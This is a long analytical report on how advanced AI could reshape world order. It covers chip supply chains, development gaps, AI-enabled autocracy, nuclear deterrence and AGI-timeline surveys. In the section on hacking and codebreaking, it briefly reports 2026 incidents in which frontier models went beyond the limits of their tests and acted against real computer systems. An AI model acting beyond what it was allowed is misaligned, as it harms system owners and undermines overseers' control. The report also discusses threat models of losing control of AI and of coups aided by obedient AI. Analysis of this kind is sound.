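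A few of them control something that both leaders need. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's best chips. Huawei's top chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that control of such bottlenecks can give a state power without military superiority. These countries could probably use that control to bargain for access to AI. Using it against Washington would be riskier, since several of them depend on American protection. AI could also erode their position by helping larger countries develop substitutes.

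Countries that buy American AI chips have few alternative suppliers for now. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. A country that dislikes American terms can still run Chinese open-weight models, but it will probably need American-designed chips to do so.

Poorer countries could fall much further behind by adopting AI later. Suppose rich countries grow at 10% a year while poor ones continue at 3% for a decade before they speed up too. The ratio of rich countries' incomes to poor countries' incomes ends up 1.9 times as large as before. If the rich countries grow at 30%, it ends up ten times as large.

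Poor countries could plausibly take much longer to adopt robots for physical work, because low wages make robots a bad investment. A $100,000 robot that lasts five years costs $20,000 a year, plus power and repairs. Using it to replace one worker saves money if the worker costs $40,000 a year but loses money if the worker costs $3,000. Poor countries also tend to have less reliable electricity and pay more to borrow. If robots in rich countries could sew clothes and assemble phones cheaply, poor countries could lose the kind of export industries that made much of East Asia richer.

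AI that works through a phone should spread much faster, and a country with few doctors or engineers may gain more from it than a country with many. So people in poor countries could become considerably better off while their governments lost influence. This would usually have little effect on the balance between the great powers, because these countries produce little of the world's output. India is an exception because its economy is already large and it aims to be a great power.

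### Rulers who no longer need workers

Governments have usually had to bargain with their populations because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Workers could strike and soldiers could refuse orders. If AI and robots did this work, those threats would lose most of their force, and rulers would have less reason to share power or wealth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI-enabled autocracy among the main dangers of very fast progress, and recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many people.

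Forethought points out that a democratic government would find it hard to keep technology from spreading, because its own companies and many voters would object. A small group that took over the United States with the help of obedient AI systems could ignore those objections. A coup in the leading country would therefore make that country more likely to outgrow the others.

Oil states offer a partial test of whether rights can survive after rulers stop depending on workers' taxes. Several Gulf monarchies have lived largely on oil revenue instead of taxes and have granted few political rights, though they share a good deal of money with their citizens. Norway's experience gives some hope that rights can survive. It also became rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions.

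Even oil-rich rulers need people to police the streets and fight. In August 1991 the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Machines might carry out such orders. Replacing nearly all workers would require cheap and capable robots, which could take decades. But a ruler might need to replace only the soldiers, police and officials whose refusal could bring the government down, a much smaller group.

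## How AI could change military power and nuclear deterrence

A lead of a few months in AI hardly changes a country's share of world output, but it might matter much more in a war. A state that could disable its rival's weapons within hours wouldn't need to outproduce it for decades. Many people who think AI could upend the world order within a few years have something like this in mind, and nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt them.

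### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the idea in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top that nobody can remove. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the argument as its supporters now make it:

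1. AI takes over AI research, progress compounds, and a small lead grows until nobody can close it.
2. The leader's AI compresses decades of military research into a few years. The results might include drone swarms, new biological weapons, missile defences that work, cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating, and automated factories to build weapons in quantity.
3. The leader uses these weapons, or just the threat of them, to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its position permanent.

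Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against a nuclear power. He hoped the United States could avoid a fight by offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on the technology in return for non-interference and a share of the benefits. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison overstates the role of technology, because Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies and smallpox weakened the Aztecs. The Aztecs also had no way to strike Spain, whereas a nuclear power can destroy an attacker's cities in roughly half an hour.

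Step 1 requires research progress to keep compounding, and the evidence for that is still weak. Step 2 also needs test ranges and factories, which AI will probably speed up less than design work. Even if both steps happen, the leader would still face nuclear forces that rivals built to survive a surprise attack.

### What a disarming strike requires

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive a nuclear attack to devastate the attacker. While both sides have one, attacking first is suicidal, even for the side with better technology. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said they expect this to last. They pointed out that America's economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, and that the American and South Korean economies together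 are about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. Yet the United States can't make Russia or North Korea give way on the issues they care about most. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, even a country with 40% of world output couldn't simply dictate to a nuclear-armed rival.

An attacker could try to escape retaliation by destroying the rival's weapons on the ground and at sea, by cutting the links between its leaders and their forces, or by shooting down its missiles in flight. The standard is extremely high. If the rival has n launchers, and the attacker has a probability p of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is

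$$p^{n}$$

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the attempts are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.95% chance for each. The attempts may not be independent, since a new way of finding launchers might work on all of them or on none. The overall chance could then be close to 99%, but the attacker would be risking retaliation against its cities by relying on a method it had never tried in a real attack.

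Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Most academics think it does, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. But the American government has long pursued "damage limitation" because it considers losing two cities very different from losing twenty. An AI that could find 90% of a rival's weapons would change little if the academics are right, but if the government is right, it would make American threats more credible and the United States could win more disputes without attacking.

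### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar is nearly useless underwater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining many weak signals, such as sounds, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and the surface wake that satellite radar might detect.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a country with a large AI lead could do this by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would find moving submarines, laser satellites would find stationary ones in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow them. Pimpale expects certain lasers to detect submarines as deep as 200 metres. That looks optimistic, since aircraft that map the seabed with lasers usually reach depths of only tens of metres, even in clear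 water.

New physics might help more. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that better superconductors could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. They also imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines goes on its first patrol. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows why a submarine's long service life could become a weakness.

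Winter-Levy doubts that AI can make submarines easy to find throughout the oceans. Searching such a large area would take an enormous number of sensors and drones, some in waters where the other side could sabotage them. Most underwater drones can't travel for long. Navies can also jam sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers as decoys. Russia and China mostly keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be fatal. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

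The Cold War partly supports both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviets were slow to adapt. So a one-sided advantage at sea can last for two decades, but this one never came close to letting the United States disarm the Soviet Union, which also had many missiles on land.

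### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which move between hiding places. The trucks are probably easier for AI to find than submarines. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and AI is good at sorting through that kind of data.

Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, it can drive away while the attacking missile is in the air. If it can go in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere in an area of about 310 square kilometres ten minutes after the last sighting, and about 2,800 after half an hour. Pimpale points out that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, though parts of western China are further than that from any sea. Better tracking and faster missiles would therefore greatly reduce the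 number of warheads an attacker needed.

The defender can cheaply increase it again by hanging netting over roads, building decoys, driving faster, or shooting down the satellites in a crisis. Lalwani, drawing on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, adds that AI could also improve military deception. Most of these measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's, which is a strong reason to think a lead in AI won't translate directly into a lead in finding launchers.

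### Missile defence

Missile defence would make a first strike easier, because the attacker could shoot down missiles that survived it. But an interceptor has to find and hit a warhead travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, among decoys that cost much less than the interceptor. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

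Pimpale's case depends on these costs falling. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender then spends ten times as much as the attacker on each missile. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the cost advantage.

However, that would be a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one. A tenfold cut would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, before counting the extra interceptors needed for decoys and misses. Even that looks difficult on the figures Pimpale gives for two rocket companies. Research, development and administration make up 49–69% of their spending, and production the rest. If AI did all the non-production work for free, total costs would fall by only a half to two thirds. To reach a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce production costs by 70–80%. Some of that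 reduction is possible, because component prices include the suppliers' own design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts are worth a few thousand. Still, a tenfold cut seems to require cheap robots or much cheaper components, in addition to cheap engineering.

Rivals would also see a missile shield being built and have years to respond. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead under any shield.

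### Command systems, hacking and codebreaking

An attacker that couldn't destroy a country's nuclear weapons might still stop anyone from ordering their use. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and aircraft. Some countries' bunkers are 700 metres underground. Several states have planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if that happens. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike if it detected signs that the leadership was gone.

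Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken these systems, and AI's hacking abilities improved very quickly in 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents in July and August in which frontier models went beyond the limits of their tests and acted against real computer systems. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. No model had beaten the institute's much easier network until April. The hard network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

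On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

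These results are good evidence that AI can already produce the sort of surprise that worries military planners. Pruet and colleagues had listed codebreaking among the advances that could upset deterrence, because a state that can read or forge a rival's messages can mislead that rival in a crisis. But two companies reached such results at about the same time, which suggests that such a lead may not last long.

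None of it is direct evidence about nuclear command networks, which are among the best protected in the world and don't all use digital technology. An attacker can't rehearse on the real network, because a test could look like the start of a war. Hacking therefore seems more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. A delay could still help an attacker that was ready to strike submarines and launchers at the same moment.

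### Whether rivals could adapt in time

All of these countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy argues that if AI gives one state a military advantage faster than others can respond, the others will be vulnerable until they adapt. Rivals can see satellites and missile shields being built and respond. They might not notice that the leading state's AI had become much better at interpreting existing images, so that kind of progress is probably more dangerous.

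The leader's own institutions would also slow it down. Its armed forces would have to test the system and plan an attack in which hundreds of weapons arrived together. Then a president would have to trust an AI system to locate every Chinese warhead, and be willing to kill a vast number of people on that basis. Pimpale expects precise, low-yield warheads to reduce the deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would make the decision easier. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, but it was probably less afraid then of what its rival might become.

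American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars already warned in 2006 that the era of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. No nuclear power has attempted a disarming strike on another since. That is some evidence for the sceptics, though the capability may have existed without anyone daring to use it.

A reliable disarming strike against Russia or China seems unlikely before 2050 if AI progress is gradual. An intelligence explosion would make such a strike much more plausible, because most of the sceptics' arguments depend on the defender having years to respond.

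### Fear of a coming advantage

A state might attack because it fears its rival will gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats this as one of three dangers of racing to build AGI, along with the rival winning and humans losing control of the AI.

A simple inequality shows how the fear could lead to an attack. Let p be the chance, in the lagging state's view, that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, and s the chance that an attack would prevent it. Let D be the harm of living under the rival's domination and C the expected cost of attacking. The attack looks worthwhile if

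$$p\,s\,D > C$$

Suppose p is 20% and s is 50%. If the state thinks nuclear war would be as bad as domination, and ignores all other downsides, it should accept up to a 10% risk of nuclear war. If it thinks nuclear war would be five times as bad, it should accept only 2%. A covert cyberattack might stay within that limit, but missile strikes on American data centres almost certainly wouldn't. Since p is only a belief, an exaggerated speech about winning the AI race could raise it as much as a real breakthrough would.

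Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues would worry more if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the lagging side loses more by attacking than by waiting, but that an abrupt jump could reverse this.

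A crisis that began for other reasons may be the more likely route to war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a potential cause of war between China and the United States. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so both sides could believe they would win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its networks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) warns that a state which thinks an enemy can find its hidden weapons may feel it has to use them before they are destroyed.

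Defences against a first strike also add to the danger. Missile trucks have more accidents when they drive faster, and letting junior officers launch weapons in case the government loses contact with them makes an unauthorised launch more likely. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 111 security practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government, feared a nuclear accident more than a deliberate attack.

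### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the fear of domination could be used to keep the peace. Under their proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks on the training of its models and, if those failed, strike its data centres.

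Sabotage is attractive because it wouldn't have to destroy anything permanently. If the leader is only three months ahead, a three-month delay would erase the lead. States have also carried out this sort of sabotage without starting a war. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

But knowing when to act is much harder than with nuclear weapons. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, while an intelligence explosion might take place inside a few ordinary-looking buildings. Even METR's staff, who worked inside Anthropic with the company's help, couldn't say precisely how much its progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might strike too early, at a harmless project, or too late. Pimpale notes that sabotage works only before the leader has trained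 sufficiently capable AI, because after that the leader can keep copies in many places.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out changes it would need to deter anyone. The proposal seems more convincing as a prediction that rivals will hack each other's AI projects than as a plan for stability. The threat to bomb data centres is the least credible part, because a state that carried it out would start a war with a nuclear power to prevent something that might never happen.

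### Restraint

The leader could instead try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince others that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Promises made today may not bind a country that later becomes overwhelmingly strong, and its leaders or their aims may change. Patell and Guest accept that reassurance would be very difficult if a decisive advantage were certain. But rivals will probably doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that it would last. In that case, the United States only has to reassure them enough that they don't attack.

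*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyse when two states would pause work on superintelligence. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race unless they think losing control of the AI would be bad enough to outweigh the prize for winning. A smaller prize makes a joint pause easier to sustain. So if governments came to believe that nuclear deterrence would survive AI, they would have less reason to race.

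RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents eight scenarios, whose outcomes include "Cold War 2", "The New '90s" and "The Corked Bottle". The scenarios are illustrations without probabilities. The '90s scenario is similar to Dario Amodei's hope that democracies with better AI could achieve an "eternal 1991". In the 1990s the United States was far ahead of every other country in wealth and military technology, but it still had to bargain with Russia over nuclear weapons.

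## When experts expect advanced AI: surveys

Most of the ways AI could upend the world order by 2050 start with AGI, or something close to it, arriving well before then. The usual way to estimate when is to ask people who know the field, as two large projects have done. One has surveyed published AI researchers three times since 2016, and the other has questioned a standing panel about once a month since June 2025. Both give central dates close to 2050, so small choices of wording and arithmetic can decide whether experts appear to expect AGI within a generation.

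### The survey of AI authors

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to people who had published the year before at any of six leading venues for AI research. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about the future of AI would be no more likely to reply than others. Of the roughly 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered. The results did not appear in a journal until October 2025, which makes them look more recent than they are.

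The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to leave out tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They had to judge only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it, and assume that science would continue without major disruption.

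Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. If F_i(t) is the probability that person i gives for arrival by year t, the combined forecast from N people is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

and the headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%. One person who is 90% sure of arrival by 2047 and another who gives it 10% average out at 50%, so the headline date may be one that few respondents would pick themselves. The method also gives a minority a lot of influence over the early dates. If a fifth of respondents gave an even chance by 2027 and everyone else gave none, the combined forecast for 2027 would be 10%, which is what the survey found.

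The three editions gave these dates:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first edition of the survey, which had only 352 respondents. Over the next six years, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved only one year earlier. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 2023 survey's wider range of venues doesn't explain the jump, because respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

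### Why the two dates are 69 years apart

The lower half of the table comes from a question about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In all three editions, the dates for full automation and for machines that can do every task were more than 60 years apart. They should be close, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

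Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before the question about occupations, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although the wording told them not to. Others may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

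The physical-work explanation looks weak. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) was in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Many AI researchers apparently expected work like their own to be among the last automated, but by late 2026 it was among the work that AI had changed most. The assumption about science also seems too small to explain the 69-year gap, unless people thought a disaster was very likely. The remaining explanations are the hard examples and the confusion with adoption, and nobody has run an experiment to separate their effects.

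2047 is the more relevant date for the balance of power, because a state could gain a great deal from AI long before machines could do every occupation. But 2047 isn't a firm estimate either, because asking about jobs instead of tasks can add 69 years to the forecast.

Even the question about tasks had two versions. Half the respondents gave the years by which they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions describe the same curve, yet the first group reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second after 34 years, in 2057. The two halves of the sample therefore disagree about whether this level of AI is more likely than not by 2050. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

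The survey also asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years, and 80% within 30 years. For AI becoming vastly better than humans at every job, the median answers were 10% after two years and 60% after 30. These answers have hardly changed since 2016, even though the expected arrival date has. So the typical respondent expected a great acceleration eventually, but probably not within two years. Some leading researchers expect more. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The paper notes that many leading researchers expect AI to matter more than all previous technological revolutions, because they think it will automate its own research.

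In early 2026 the 2023 survey was still the latest large one, according to Sarma and colleagues. A newer survey of AI researchers has come out since, and Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023 about 35% wanted slower progress, while 38% wanted it to speed up. The two surveys probably worded the question differently, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. The new result also concerns what researchers want, so it doesn't update the 2047 date.

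### The expert panel's dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is designed to survey the same people repeatedly and score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. The panel has 339 chosen experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

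Its eighth round of questions, or wave, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included the panel's forecast for AGI. The definition, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
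- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters put the 50% point at 2047.

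It would be easy to report this as "experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050", but the 2050 date applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance, one has to multiply:

$$P(\text{AGI by 2050}) \approx 0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The same calculation gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50% around 2057.

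The 40% is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose there are only three experts:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Third | 60% | 30% | 18% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' overall forecasts is 50%. Other combinations of answers would put the true median below 40%, so finding it requires the individual answers.

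Experts also disagree more than the medians show. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical expert is, and some experts' whole ranges will lie well before or after it. One of the panel's early questions was whether, by 2040, AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

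The question is also about whether a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so an expert who expects AGI in 2045 might add a few years for colleagues to be convinced. The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so there may be no panel to vote at most of the dates in question.

### Comparing the surveys

The panel's AGI looks easier to build than high-level machine intelligence, because it needs no robots, can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and can cost several times as much as a person. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. One would expect both differences to make its date earlier, but the overall 50% point is about ten years later.

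This is probably partly because the panel's system has to be on sale and convince a majority, while the AI authors only had to judge what was feasible. Their forecast of 2047 also assumes that nothing seriously disrupts science. The panel includes more economists and policy experts too, but this may matter less than it seems. In the first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert were statistically significant, about 8%, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. The remaining difference could easily come from the format, since changing it moved the AI authors' answers by 17 years.

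Other surveys have used different thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey, asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Because the thresholds differ, differences between the medians of all these surveys don't necessarily show a change in opinion. Comparisons within a series are much more reliable, and the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is the best evidence that AI researchers as a group changed their minds.

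### How important AI will be by 2040

The panel has also forecast AI's effect on society, which is more relevant to world order than AGI is. It used Nate Silver's scale, which works like the Richter scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

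In the April and May 2026 wave, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The institute has also used the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, so the experts' figures for levels 9 and 10 together imply about a 35% chance of something like transformative AI by 2040.

That 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their other answers. The two figures can be consistent, because AI could transform society without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI. But the 35% is an average, which a few very high estimates can raise, while the 20% is calculated from medians. The difference therefore doesn't show that the typical expert expects AI to be transformative before it is general.

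The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The level superforecasters chose most often rose from 7 to 8.

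These changes are modest for nine months in which AI improved quickly. Many individual forecasts moved further, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one. Some may have had good reasons, but a fall from "electricity" to "credit cards" over that period suggests that many answers on this scale are rough impressions.

### A question the first report got wrong

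The panel's experts estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of AI progress. Their average answer was 23%. The panel's first report, in November 2025, presented this as the average expert's probability of "rapid" progress by 2030, which the experts hadn't given.

The difference is easy to miss, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through why it matters. Take an expert who sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 15% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The best forecast of the panel's vote is then

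$$0.10 \times 90\% + 0.90 \times 15\% = 22.5\%$$

which is more than twice the expert's actual probability. Another expert could reach a similar answer by thinking that rapid progress is quite likely but that the panel will be slow to admit it. Some respondents probably didn't do this sum at all and just gave their own probability, as at least one superforecaster later admitted. Nobody can now tell who answered which question.

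The institute corrected the report's wording but defended the question, arguing that a vote can be scored in 2030, while people might argue forever about whether progress had been "rapid". That is a good reason to include such a question, but titotal is right that the survey should include a direct one too. The error affected one of 18 questions. The question about AGI has a milder version of the same problem, because it concerns the chance of a majority rather than the size of the vote.

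Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected that even the "slow" scenario was far too advanced for 2030, and put the chance of reaching it by then at well under 0.1%. That objection now looks wrong about software, though household robots have further to go to match the scenario. Headlines from later waves can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the institute's blog post on a February wave left out nuance that was in the full report. Good Judgment had an interest in the disputed question, because it sells superforecasters' services and the question was when AI would outperform them.

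### Who answers

The people most interested in AI tend to give much earlier dates. Volunteers who made predictions for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Most of the 111 security practitioners cited earlier on nuclear accidents expect AGI-like systems within a few years, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

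Following the field closely may lead these groups to expect AGI soon, or people who already expect it soon may be more likely to follow the field. Short-term forecasting results haven't settled which explanation is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 developments about as well as those who expected it later.

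The survey of authors was less exposed to this problem, because it invited everyone who had published at certain venues and the invitation revealed little about the survey. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the 15% who replied differed from the rest and found nothing that would change the results much. But respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, while experience and citations made no significant difference. The dates people gave therefore probably depend a good deal on the opinions of those around them.

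Expertise in AI also doesn't imply skill at forecasting it. Superforecasters are good at forecasting geopolitics, but they underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress even more than AI experts did (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

### Since May 2026

The panel's next two waves covered the risks and benefits of AI, mostly under different assumptions about how fast it advances by 2030. If progress is rapid, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. Emerging and developing economies would grow by close to 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. Poorer countries as a group would therefore still be catching up with richer ones, though more slowly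 than now. The median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth in advanced economies.

Advanced AI could change politics more than economic output. Of the ten largest economies, only China and Russia are now classed as authoritarian. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be classed as authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

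All these surveys came before autumn 2026, when METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November after working on it with Claude, and the community around the proof checker Lean certified it as correct. The AI authors surveyed in 2023 had given AI an even chance of solving a problem of that kind by 2050. Their question required the AI to work without human help, so the proof doesn't strictly meet it, because Alpöge guided the approach. But few of those respondents would give the same date today.

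A new survey would therefore probably produce earlier dates for AGI, though it is hard to guess how much earlier. The authors' median moved by 13 years after the release of ChatGPT, which brought AI to wide public attention. Mathematics is only one of the many occupations in the panel's definition, and an economist who doubts that AI can run a sales team or a law firm might not be persuaded by a proof.

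## When advanced AI is expected: trends, models and individual forecasters

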